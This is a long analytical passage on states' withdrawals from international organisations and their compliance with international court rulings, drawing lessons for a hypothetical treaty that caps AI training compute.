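The United States got what it wanted by threatening to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018. The union is a UN agency that sets the terms on which national postal services deliver each other's mail, including the fees they pay one another. Its fees for small parcels favoured developing countries, a group that still included China, and American sellers complained that this subsidised their Chinese competitors. In October 2018 the United States gave the required year's notice. In September 2019, about three weeks before the exit would have taken effect, the members agreed to let the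 United States set its own fees from the following July, and it then withdrew its notice.

The case supports both arguments. One large member extracted a concession by threatening to leave, which is an example of hold-up. But the union kept that member, mail service continued, and the notice period gave everyone time to negotiate.

The union could make its concession because higher fees cost other members money but did not defeat the organisation's purpose. A body that restricts a harmful activity has less room to bargain. In 1959 several whaling states threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over changes to its quotas. Britain and Japan stayed after the commission adjusted its policies, while the Netherlands left and returned in 1962. If the commission keeps a member by allowing it to kill more whales, it gives up part of the purpose of that membership.

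Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write in Good Authority that a wish to negotiate change motivated two-thirds of withdrawals from international organisations, though exit alone rarely produced deep reform. Threats to leave become less believable with repetition, which limits how often a government can use them.

### Whether stronger bodies lose more members

In several tests, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. They also found that tough enforcement did not make exit more likely. If states left mainly to escape control, organisations with more power over their members should lose more of them.

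Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, reached the opposite conclusion using an earlier version of the same data, with 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. They measured authority by pooling, meaning whether an organisation takes binding decisions by majority vote, and by delegation, a score from 0 to 6 that gives three points for an independent secretariat and the rest for powers of enforcement, dispute settlement and monitoring. They then estimated each member's chance of leaving each organisation in a given year, using a statistical method suited to rare events.

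With other factors held at their averages, pooling more than doubled the probability of exit. Moving from the lowest delegation score to the highest nearly quadrupled it, although delegation had no clear effect before 1990. Both effects were stronger for democracies, and for the most autocratic states they were too small to distinguish from zero. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild attribute this difference to the greater political damage that elected governments suffer at home from decisions they could not block.

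Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) report in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* that a third study, by Dijkstra and Ghassim in 2024, found no relationship. The studies may disagree largely because each team measures authority differently. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild built their own scores because the established databases cover too few organisations, and the triple weight they give an independent secretariat is a judgement call. Their main results held when they combined the components differently.

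Even if they are right, the absolute risk of exit is small. Their data contain 188 exits in about 162,000 member-years, or roughly one for every 860 years of membership. Even at double that rate, exit would be very rare in any one year. The studies also cover only states that chose to join, and a government that dislikes strong oversight may never have joined. So the finding of no link does not mean that states are indifferent to an overseer's powers.

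### Notice periods and the decision to join

The insurance argument predicts that exit terms affect how many states join. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested a version of this prediction on 619 environmental agreements. States have an incentive to free-ride on such agreements, since a country that stays out still benefits from cleaner air or recovering fish stocks. A long notice period might attract members because each would know that the others could not leave suddenly.

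The study sorted the agreements by notice period and modelled which ones states signed between 2004 and 2014, allowing for the influence one state's signature can have on another's. In the main model, the odds that a state would sign were over ten times higher for an agreement with more than twelve months' notice than for one with exactly twelve. Agreements with shorter notice, or with no stated period, attracted fewer signatures.

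This result is weaker evidence for long notice periods than it appears. Only about 2 percent of the agreements, roughly a dozen treaties, required more than twelve months' notice. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on data from 1994 to 2004, the effect reversed, and long notice was associated with fewer signatures. They suggest that the effect changed over time, but with so few treaties, the reversal could also reflect other features of those particular agreements.

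Familiarity had a clearer effect. A state that had already signed four agreements with the same notice period had roughly twice the odds of signing as a state that had signed one. Negotiators may therefore lose some signatures simply because their exit clause is unusual.

The study does not settle whether an exit right brings in more members, because it compares treaties by length of notice period and groups those that forbid exit with others that state no period. It also does not test whether states with an exit right accept deeper duties. It does suggest that states avoid some deeper duties, since agreements that provided for sanctions or gave more power to an international body attracted fewer signatures.

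Koremenos and Nau studied how negotiators chose the notice period in 86 agreements. According to Peacock and colleagues' summary, longer notice was more common where members had a stronger temptation to break the rules. Negotiators apparently believe that notice deters opportunism. But the United States suspended the INF Treaty on the same day it gave notice, which is a reason to doubt that notice has this effect.

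### How the remaining members respond

Leaving would be less tempting if the other members punished it. Schmidt tested whether they do, using 222 cases in which one state was the first to leave a treaty that continued for the others. He compared the remaining members with similar states that had never belonged to the treaty. Among treaties that the departing state had already joined, he counted how many each group ratified before and after the state announced its exit.

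Over the seven years after an exit, the treaty's members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties relative to non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members hardly changed their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that the damage comes more from broken relations with particular partners than from a general reputation for unreliability.

The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, though only nine of the 222 cases concerned security. The sample includes many minor exits that upset nobody, so the average probably understates the reaction to a serious one.

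This result weakens the credibility argument somewhat, because it means that even a lawful exit hurts the state that leaves. Schmidt also found no general decline in cooperation before an exit was announced, but he measured cooperation by ratifications of other treaties. That measure does not show whether partners had invested less in the original treaty because they feared an exit, which is the central claim of the credibility argument. A loss of 29 ratifications over seven years would also matter little to a government that believed its security was at stake.

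### When one departure is enough

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. The country had previously withdrawn from 18 organisations in total and from no more than two in a single year, according to Good Authority.

However, only six of the 66 meet the dataset's definition of a formal international organisation. They include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the non-UN entries are forums, funds and coalitions. A few bodies on the list have no member states, so the United States cannot withdraw from them. One is the UN University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2026 study. The United States kept its seats in the UN, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence. Most of the bodies it can leave have waiting periods, so some announced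 exits may never happen.

A count of exits does not show how much each one matters. It gives a departure from the lead and zinc group the same weight as the American departure from the World Health Organization, which took effect the same month. Counting exits is a reasonable way to study states' general habits, but a poor way to estimate the risk to a treaty that depends on one or two members, such as a compute cap that works only if both the United States and China observe it.

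In their 2024 study of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals do not on average make an organisation more likely to die. The exit of a founding member raises the risk, while the exit of an economically powerful member is associated with a better chance of survival, perhaps because it prompts reform or because the state later returns. But they count an organisation as dead only if it falls below three members, holds no full meeting for ten years or loses its secretariat. A disarmament treaty could therefore count as surviving even after losing the only member that had the weapon.

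A leading power's exit may also lead other states to leave. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's model, the odds that a member would leave were roughly twenty times higher in the year after the organisation's largest economy left. Some of these states may have shared the leader's complaint and might have left anyway.

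How much a right to leave weakens a treaty also depends on what the treaty provides. When an organisation can reserve its benefits for members, a state that leaves loses them, and those who stay can often carry on. But a limit on a dangerous technology protects everyone only as long as every capable state observes it. A capable state that leaves can still benefit from the others' restraint while it builds what they have given up. The insurance model predicts that a state will use its exit right in this situation.

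The insurance argument also applies less well to the strongest states. It explains why a state that others can outvote wants a way out, but a power that can veto an organisation's decisions already has protection against them. For such a state, an exit right is mainly a source of leverage, and its partners have more reason to fear its departure than an average member's. The tendency of states to return offers little reassurance, because a state could build the weapon the treaty was meant to prevent while outside it and still have that weapon when it rejoined.

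## Binding rulings and how often states comply

Most states that join a treaty stay in it, so an overseer's influence depends largely on whether its members carry out its decisions. International courts offer the best evidence, because their rulings are public and name the state that must act. In 2018 the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) called compliance with its judgments "nearly total", in a speech quoted in Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*. At the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, states had fully carried out only 16 of 112 judgments by mid-2013. The two courts handle different disputes, but part of the gap comes from how people count compliance.

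### What counts as compliance

Compliance means that a state does what a ruling requires. It is easy to confuse with implementation, effectiveness and reporting. In the invented example, country A is ordered to halt a training run within a week. Country A complies if the run stops on time. It implements the order if a minister signs a decree that gives the order force in domestic law. The order is effective if stopping the run makes a dangerous model less likely to appear. Country A reports if its foreign ministry writes to the agency that the run has stopped, though that report may be false.

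Each of these can happen without the others. Country A complies without implementing anything if the company runs out of money and stops the training run on its own. Its compliance has no effect if the company then trains the same model in a country outside the treaty.

Measured compliance rates also depend on what is counted. Suppose a human rights court finds that a state jailed a journalist under a law against insulting officials, and orders the state to pay her $20,000 and repeal the law. The state pays promptly but leaves the law in place.

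| Way of counting | How the state scores |
|---|---|
| Whole judgments, full compliance only | Not compliant |
| Whole judgments, with a category for partial compliance | Partly compliant |
| Single measures | One of two carried out, or 50 percent |
| Payments only | Compliant |

The journalist has her money in every row, and in every row the next journalist can still go to prison.

Researchers also have to decide how long to give a state before they call it non-compliant. *A Radiographic Analysis of Compliance with the Decisions of the Inter-American Court* (Silva Abbott, 2020) sorts that court's judgments up to the end of 2018 into full compliance, partial compliance, unfulfilled and pending. Counting more judgments as pending instead of unfulfilled would make a state's record look better even if its conduct stayed the same.

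### Final judgments of the International Court of Justice

Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, examined 14 judgments and found that states generally defer to final judgments. Paulson counted a state as compliant if it accepted the judgment as final and performed its obligations reasonably and in good faith, but assumed compliance where there was little information and nobody had complained in public. That assumption is reasonable for a border dispute, since a neighbour can see whether soldiers have left and has good reason to protest if they haven't. It would be unsafe for an order to stop a training run, because other governments may be unable to observe whether the run has stopped.

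Three other studies that Webb summarises agree with Paulson. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book, which also covers the Court's earlier decades, found a largely positive record of compliance with judgments. Aloysius Llamzon (2008) and Heather Jones (2012) found that no state had openly defied a final judgment since the Nicaragua case of the 1980s.

Counting only open defiance misses cases in which a state accepts a ruling but fails to comply with it. The ICJ's 2004 Avena judgment required the United States to have the conviction of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, reviewed. President George W. Bush accepted the judgment and told state courts to apply it, but Texas executed Medellín in 2008 without the required review.

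The earlier studies identify five judgments since Nicaragua with weaker compliance, though compliance with some of them later improved. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a border area over which Chad and Libya had fought. Libya at first rejected the ruling, but in May UN observers reported that Libyan troops had left. Nigeria refused to give up the Bakassi Peninsula after the Court awarded it to Cameroon in 2002. It agreed to withdraw only in 2006, after mediation by the UN Secretary-General's office. A researcher coding Nigeria's conduct in 2003 and another coding it in 2010 could therefore correctly reach opposite results.

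Webb finds more mixed compliance in the decade before her study. She counts five judgments with full compliance, four with partial compliance, four with none and five that imposed no obligation because the Court had rejected the claims. (These add up to 18, although she gives the total as 20.) Of the 13 judgments that imposed obligations, states complied fully with 38 percent and at least partly with 69 percent.

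With so few cases, a change of mind about one or two would move those percentages a lot, and several of the codings are debatable:

- Uganda counts as fully compliant because it paid the first of five annual instalments of $65 million that it owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo.
- A March 2023 judgment on frozen Iranian assets counts as "no compliance" because nobody had reported talks on compensation by October.
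- Japan counts as non-compliant because it started a new Antarctic whaling programme after the Court ruled against the old one in 2014. The order itself concerned the old programme, so a narrow reader of its text could call Japan compliant.

### Provisional measures

States obey the ICJ's temporary orders much less often. The Court settled only in 2001 that these orders are binding, in a case Germany had brought against the United States to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Arizona executed him despite the Court's order to wait. Since the 2001 ruling, states have complied about half the time, according to a 2023 analysis by Matei Alexianu that Beamguard cites in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*. Beamguard adds that the rate is falling. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) also puts non-compliance at around half of cases since 2001, but it may be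 relying on the same count, so its agreement adds little.

Schulte had already noted the gap in compliance between temporary orders and final judgments in 2004. Two likely reasons are that provisional measures often require a government to stop something it is doing at that moment, and that the Court issues them after a short hearing, while the facts are still in dispute, whereas a final judgment follows years of argument. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and the Kremlin's spokesman immediately rejected the order.

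The Court also receives disputes that other bodies have failed to handle. Beamguard cites a count in which 15 of 26 recent orders arose from situations where the UN Security Council was deadlocked or uninterested.

An order to halt a training run would resemble provisional measures in that it would be urgent, rest on evidence the government disputes, and interrupt work the government may consider vital. States' compliance with provisional measures is therefore a better guide to how they would treat such an order than their compliance with final judgments.

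States are far more reliable at reporting to the Court than at complying with its orders. According to Völkerrechtsblog, they have filed a compliance report every time the Court required one, though it did not require one from Russia in 2022. But a state may file reports and still not comply. A 2020 order in a genocide case brought by The Gambia required Myanmar to report every six months, and Myanmar submitted twelve reports. Völkerrechtsblog nevertheless lists it with Russia and Israel as states whose non-compliance has badly damaged the Court's reputation.

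### Publishing the compliance reports

Until recently outsiders could not compare such reports with events, because the Court kept them confidential. In December 2025 it amended Article 78 of its rules, with effect from 2 February 2026. The old article let the Court ask the parties for information about how they were carrying out provisional measures. The new one has two parts:

1. The Court may require a report on the measures a state has taken, and may set a deadline.
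2. The Court must ask the parties for their views and then publish the report, or parts of it, "as soon as possible". If a party objects, the Court may decide not to publish.

The reporting power only formalizes existing practice, because the Court had been asking for such information since at least 1998. The real change is that publication is now the norm. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) describes this as a clean break, though Völkerrechtsblog cites one precedent, in fisheries cases whose correspondence the Court printed in 1975.

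The Court applied the idea before the amendment took effect. On 12 January 2026, as hearings opened in the Myanmar case, it published all twelve reports, almost 1,600 pages, together with The Gambia's comments on them. Neither side objected, so the case does not show what the Court will do when a state objects. The Court may also publish the parties' written arguments, but according to a commentary that Völkerrechtsblog cites, it has never done so over an express objection. If it treats compliance reports the same way, any state will be able to keep its reports secret by objecting, including the states with the most to hide.

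Publishing a state's reports could put pressure on its government, and it gives journalists, investigators and other courts a text to check against events. But *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* warns that publication may also make reporting worse, because a state that expects it may refuse to file or may write a flattering account for the public. The new article also gives the opposing state no express right to reply, which The Gambia had under the 2020 order. Three judges have monitored compliance with provisional measures orders since a reform in December 2020, but their assessments remain confidential.

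### The European Court of Human Rights

In the European system, member governments supervise each other's compliance through the Committee of Ministers, which keeps a case open until it is satisfied that the state has done enough. The Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026) records 921 new cases and 949 closed cases in 2025, with 3,889 still pending at the end of the year.

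Those totals cover only current member states, so they leave out Russia, which has ignored the system since its expulsion. Another 3,025 cases against Russia are pending, almost 44 percent of the combined total of 6,914.

Closures exceeded new cases, but the ratio between them is not a compliance rate. Many of the closed cases came from judgments delivered years earlier. The Committee also closes some cases because no further remedy for the applicant is possible, rather than because the state provided one.

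The more useful distinction is between leading and repetitive cases. A leading case reveals a new problem in a country's law or practice, and the state usually has to fix that problem as well as compensate the applicant. A repetitive case arises from a problem already identified in a leading case. If the jailed journalist were the fourth to win against the same law, her case would be repetitive. The Committee could close it once she had received compensation and had her conviction erased, while the leading case stayed open.

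Only 194 of the 949 closures in 2025 were leading cases, and the Council of Europe warns that closing repetitive cases is not a reliable sign of progress. The number of pending leading cases rose slightly, from 1,149 to 1,162, and 526 of them were more than five years old. However, the Committee closed 20 percent more leading cases than in 2024, including 85 that had been pending for over five years. The system produces reforms, but slowly, and new problems arise at least as fast as old ones are resolved.

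States also differ widely, which an average does not show. Austria has had 444 cases since it joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Committee has closed 441 of them. It has closed 199 of Azerbaijan's 596. Azerbaijan's government sent the Committee nothing between 18 March 2025 and the end of the year.

### The Inter-American Court of Human Rights

The American Convention on Human Rights does not assign a political body to supervise judgments, so the Inter-American Court does it. The state reports on what it has done, the victims and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights comment, and the judges decide which measures the state has carried out. Besides money, the judges often order public apologies, the prosecution of officials and changes to the law.

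States had fully complied with 16 of the 112 judgments, or 14 percent, that the Court had issued by mid-2011 and reviewed by mid-2013. These figures exclude two judgments against Trinidad and Tobago, which left the system and stopped reporting. Full compliance means carrying out every measure in a judgment, so a state that has paid compensation, apologised and changed the law has still not fully complied if one prosecution remains unfinished.

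Counting each measure separately gives a very different result. The table covers the three states with the most judgments against them in that period. Its last two columns include the five most common kinds of order: compensation, publication of the judgment, public acknowledgement of responsibility, prosecution and law reform.

| State | Judgments | Fully carried out | Single measures | Fully carried out |
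|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 24 | 2 (8%) | 67 | 31 (46%) |
| Guatemala | 14 | 0 | 45 | 22 (49%) |
| Colombia | 11 | 0 | 37 | 18 (49%) |
| Total | 49 | 2 (4%) | 149 | 71 (48%) |

The same governments' conduct yields a compliance rate of 4 percent or 48 percent, depending on how compliance is counted. The lower figure wrongly makes the Court look powerless, since these states paid many victims and made many public apologies. The higher figure gives publishing a newspaper notice the same weight as convicting a general.

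In Colombia's eleven cases, the government had paid all the compensation in six and part of it in the other five. It had not completed the required prosecutions in any of the eleven. In six cases its courts had punished at least one person, which the count treats as partial compliance.

### Why a high rate can mislead

Compliance rates cover only disputes that reach a court, and governments have a large say in which ones do. A state can decline to accept jurisdiction, settle early, or litigate only questions on which losing would do it little harm. The United States, for example, ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction while Nicaragua's case against it was still under way. Disputes in which it would be most likely to lose and then ignore the ruling now rarely come before the Court, so they no longer lower the compliance rate. Llamzon suspects that the judges also became more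 cautious about taking disputes after the Nicaragua case.

Cases under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea fit this explanation. Webb counts 15 final rulings by that treaty's tribunals and finds that states appear to have complied with all but one. Many of the disputes were technical and concerned a single issue, such as the release of a detained ship. The exception was the 2016 ruling against China over the South China Sea. China, a great power with a strategic interest in the dispute, called the ruling "null and void".

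According to Webb, earlier studies of the ICJ found little or no sign that states comply more often when both sides chose to bring the case than when one sued the other under an old treaty. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, which is that consent explains compliance. But the studies could compare only cases that reached the Court, and the objection is mainly about cases that never did.

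A high compliance rate can also mean that the duties were easy, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They define a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by breaking it. As treaties get deeper, states gain more from cheating, so larger penalties are needed to deter them.

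Suppose a state would gain 1 unit from breaking a mild compute cap and 10 from breaking a strict one, and would lose 3 to the other parties' retaliation in either case. It would comply with the mild cap and break the strict one. If the cap were set at ten times the compute of the largest training run any company planned, every state would comply and the treaty would change nothing. Perfect compliance with such a cap would not show that states would obey a strict one.

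The Colombian figures are consistent with this argument. The government carried out the easy measures but fell short on those that threatened its own officials and their allies. Because the figures compare measures within the same judgments, neither the choice of cases nor the character of the state can explain this difference.

### The managerial reply

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American international lawyers, gave a more hopeful account in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argue that states generally intend to keep their treaties, because governments negotiated the terms to suit their interests and reconsidering every duty each time it applies would take a lot of effort. When a state falls short, the usual causes are unclear rules, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time that large changes take. Because punishment addresses none of these causes, they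 recommend managing compliance through reports, clarification of the rules, and technical and financial help.

War has made it hard for Ukraine to trace and pay applicants, yet the Committee of Ministers closed 97 Ukrainian cases in 2025. It closed 146 Romanian cases that year, more than for any other member, and the Council of Europe suggests that better-resourced coordination within Romania's government helped. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaragua's waters. Colombia answered that the judges "never ordered us to leave" and that its navy could go on patrolling there. The order's wording is consistent with that reading, so a clearer order might have prevented the argument.

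Some breaches do not fit the managerial account. Azerbaijan did not need foreign money in 2025 to answer the letters sent to it, and Russia understood the order to suspend its invasion. Unclear wording can also be an excuse, since a government that dislikes a ruling has a reason to find it ambiguous.

Downs and his colleagues accept that many breaches are innocent, but expect such breaches mostly where duties are shallow. The Colombian prosecutions are hard to assign to either side, because convicting soldiers for old massacres requires evidence and capable prosecutors as well as political will, and an outside observer cannot easily tell which was missing.

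Offering help is one way to test why a state failed to comply with a ruling. Money, advice and clearer instructions should improve compliance if the state was unable to comply or confused about what to do, but should change little if the government did not want to obey. If the United States or China failed to obey an order to halt a training run, lack of money would be an unlikely excuse. Lack of legal authority over the company would be more plausible, at least in the United States.

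## How a binding ruling fails inside a state

An international court's ruling can bind a state without giving anyone inside it a legal duty to carry it out. Ministers, judges, governors and companies are bound by national law, which may not require them to comply. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so it can be in breach of international law even when all its officials have followed national law.

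### From the ruling to the person who must act

In the invented example, the council's order to halt a training run has to reach the engineers at a private company who can stop it. The order can fail at five points on its way to them:

- The executive receives the order and may reject it or leave it unanswered.
- If no law lets a minister stop a training run, the legislature has to pass one, and it may vote the bill down or never take it up.
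- National courts may decide that the order has no force in domestic law, or that obeying it would violate the constitution.
- In a federal country, a regional government may control the matter and decline to act.
- The company may sue, stall, or move the run somewhere else.

Each extra step lowers the odds. If four institutions had to act, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of doing so in time, the order would succeed only 41 percent of the time. Some rulings need a single act. In 2002 the ICJ told Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, and Belgium gave the required notifications the next day, according to Jones, in *Why Comply?*

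### Direct application and the need for a statute

In the Netherlands, a ratified and published treaty becomes part of national law without a statute, and judges must set aside a Dutch law that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. In the United Kingdom, a treaty creates no rights or duties that courts can enforce until Parliament passes an act giving it effect. Lawyers call the Dutch approach monist and the British one dualist.

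The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished self-executing treaties, which judges can apply directly, from treaties that need a statute first.

Direct application would probably help an AI treaty less than it seems to. A judge can apply a provision only if it is precise enough to decide a case. A ban on training any model above a stated amount of computation might qualify, but a duty to "take the necessary measures" would not, because it leaves the choice of measures to the government. Most legal systems also require a statute before a court can punish anyone for a crime. A country whose judges apply treaties directly might not give the same force to an international body's later rulings.

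### The Avena judgment in Texas

American authorities failed to tell 51 Mexican citizens that they could contact their consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required. State courts later sentenced all 51 to death. In March 2004 the ICJ held in the Avena case that each prisoner was entitled to a review of his conviction and sentence, even if he had raised the violation too late under state rules. Because these were state convictions, the review fell mainly to state courts.

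On 28 February 2005, President Bush declared that state courts would give effect to the judgment, but on 7 March his government withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico sue. The protocol has no withdrawal clause. The default rule in Article 56 requires a year's notice where it allows withdrawal at all, but the notice in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol concerning the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes* gives no waiting period.

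The United States' withdrawal from the Optional Protocol did not cancel the Avena judgment. A State Department spokeswoman said the aim was to guard against future judgments that might interfere in ways the United States had not expected when it joined, according to JURIST's *US withdraws from world court protocol on consular access after unfavorable ruling* (2005). The United States had been the first country to use the protocol, in its case against Iran over the hostages taken in 1979, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *U.S. Abandons Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations*.

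José Medellín, on death row in Texas for murder, relied on both the judgment and Bush's memorandum. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals dismissed his application, and the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), upheld the dismissal by 6 votes to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the United States had an international duty to comply. He held that the duty was not law that a Texas court had to apply, for three main reasons:

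- The UN Charter says that each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act later.
- The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts enforced ICJ judgments automatically, the President and Congress would lose the choice not to comply.
- Nobody had named a single country whose courts treat ICJ judgments as binding domestic law, although 47 states belonged to the protocol.

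The President's memorandum failed as well. His power had to come from Congress or the constitution, and a treaty that needed a statute to take effect did not let him enforce it without one. Roberts relied on a framework from a 1952 case, in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing private steel mills during the Korean War. A president who tried to halt a company's training run on the authority of a treaty council alone would face much the same objection.

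Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it pointless to search a treaty's text for whether it was self-executing. Countries such as the United Kingdom always need a statute to give a treaty domestic effect, so negotiators from many legal systems have little reason to specify what one country's judges should do. He also warned that the United States had ratified about 70 treaties with similar clauses on the ICJ. His point about drafting is persuasive, but the majority's rule is the law, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty with the United States has to plan for it.

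Roberts left Congress free to fix the problem by passing a statute. Congress had already passed one for the World Bank's investment arbitration centre, telling federal courts to enforce its awards of money as if they were final state court judgments, but it never passed one for Avena. In July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed him on 5 August, and the ICJ later found that the United States had breached that order too.

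In 2011 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 against delaying the execution of Humberto Leal Garcia while a bill to carry out the Avena judgment was before Congress. The Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know Foreign Nationals and the Death Penalty* counts six executions in Texas of prisoners covered by the judgment, none of whom had received the review it required. Texas executed the sixth, Roberto Moreno Ramos, in November 2018, according to CGLJ's *Texas Executes Man in Contravention of Multiple International Legal Decisions*.

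Oklahoma treated the same judgment differently. In May 2004 its criminal appeals court halted the execution of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, and the governor commuted his sentence the same day. Neither the court nor the governor needed a federal statute to act. Texas was also free to comply under American law, but nobody in Washington had the legal power to force it to.

### Italy's Constitutional Court

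Italy's government and parliament tried to obey the ICJ, but the country's constitutional court stopped them. The dispute concerned state immunity, the rule that one country's courts may not try another state for its official acts. German forces had deported Luigi Ferrini from Italy to forced labour in 1944, and in 2004 Italy's highest ordinary court let him sue Germany. Other victims then sued too. Germany took Italy to the ICJ, which ruled by 12 votes to 3 in February 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. The ICJ ordered Italy to ensure that the judgments violating that immunity ceased to have effect, by legislation or any other method it chose.

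In January 2013, Italy's parliament passed a law that required judges to decline such cases and allowed finished ones to be reopened. A court in Florence then asked the Constitutional Court whether this was lawful. In Judgment 238, of 22 October 2014, the Constitutional Court struck the provision down. It accepted the ICJ's account of international law, but held that the Italian constitution guarantees everyone access to a court to defend fundamental rights, and that no international rule can enter Italian law if it conflicts with such a basic principle. It also held that the Italian statute giving effect to the UN Charter was invalid, but only to the extent that it required Italy to obey this particular ICJ judgment.

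The court was defending people who had suffered terribly and had no other judge to turn to, and other constitutional courts, including Germany's, claim a similar power to protect their constitution's core. But international law did not excuse Italy, which was still in breach. Every country writes its own constitution, so if a conflict with domestic law excused a state, each party to a treaty could decide for itself which rulings bound it.

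Claimants continued to bring new cases, and some tried to have German state property in Rome seized and sold. Germany sued Italy again on 29 April 2022. The next day, the Italian government issued a decree that stopped the seizures and created a fund, financed by Italian taxpayers, to compensate victims of German crimes. Germany then dropped its request for an urgent order. The Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in July 2023.

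### Russia's law of 2015

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights prompted Russia to create a procedure through which its government could ask permission not to comply with such rulings. In 2013 the court ruled against Russia's ban on voting by prisoners, in a case brought by Sergey Anchugov and Vladimir Gladkov. In July 2014 it awarded about €1.87 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up through tax claims.

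A Russian law of December 2015 allowed the authorities to ask the Constitutional Court whether carrying out a particular ruling would be compatible with the constitution. If the court decided it would not be, no official could carry it out.

The court used the power in both cases, but its grounds were less weak in the one on prisoner voting. The constitution itself denies the vote to people a court has sentenced to imprisonment, and the chapter containing that ban can be changed only by adopting a new constitution. In April 2016 the judges found that Russia could not lift the ban, but suggested that lawmakers could create milder sentences that did not count as imprisonment. Russia introduced one, and the Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2019.

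In January 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not pay Yukos shareholders the compensation ordered by the European Court of Human Rights. No article of the constitution forbids such a payment, and the judges relied instead on broad principles such as equality and the duty to pay taxes. Russia has not paid. By the end of 2025 it owed more than €3 billion, including interest, under all its unpaid judgments, according to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026).

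The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected in 2016 that a state may choose how to carry out a judgment but not whether to. Russian officials could cite Italy as a precedent, and the reasoning in the two countries looks similar, but the governments acted differently. The Italian government had argued for compliance, lost, and then looked for a way to satisfy Germany. Russia's justice ministry asked for the ruling that released Russia from payment.

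### Prisoners' votes in the United Kingdom

John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged a British statute that denied the vote to all convicted prisoners in custody. In October 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that such a general ban violated the right to free elections. The judgment did not say which prisoners should have the vote, and no British court blocked it.

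Only Parliament could change the statute. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British judges can declare that an act of Parliament conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they must go on applying it. A Scottish court made such a declaration in 2007, and the ban stayed in force.

British ministers held two consultations on prisoner voting and postponed a decision. In November 2010 the European Court of Human Rights set a six-month deadline for a bill to change the ban. Prime Minister David Cameron had told Parliament that the thought of giving prisoners the vote made him physically ill, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended giving the vote to prisoners serving a year or less, but the government never introduced the bill.

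In 2017 British ministers proposed settling the dispute over prisoner voting without new legislation, by changing official guidance so that prisoners on temporary release or home curfew could vote. They expected this to affect about 100 people at any time, in a country with more than 80,000 prisoners. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers accepted the plan and closed the case in December 2018, thirteen years after the judgment.

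Whether the United Kingdom complied is debatable. The ruling condemned a blanket ban, and the ban was arguably no longer blanket once it had a small exception. But almost everyone the old rule kept from voting still could not vote. Because the order was vague, ministers could delay and eventually settle the matter with that small exception.

### National laws against chemical weapons

Human rights judgments mostly require a state to correct its own conduct, but a technology treaty also has to control what factories, universities and companies do. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. The party must back the ban with criminal penalties and apply them to its own citizens wherever they are. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation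 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires governments to ensure that anyone who makes, holds or transfers toxic chemicals does so only for peaceful purposes. They cannot do that without information from private firms. In the United Kingdom, industry, universities and government bodies send data to the government, which passes declarations to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

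The convention had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. By 31 July 2025, more than 28 years after it entered into force, 130 of them had laws covering all of what the inspectorate calls the initial measures, the legal minimum for a country without a relevant chemical industry. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and the other 27 had no such law or had not reported one. The table's figures come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

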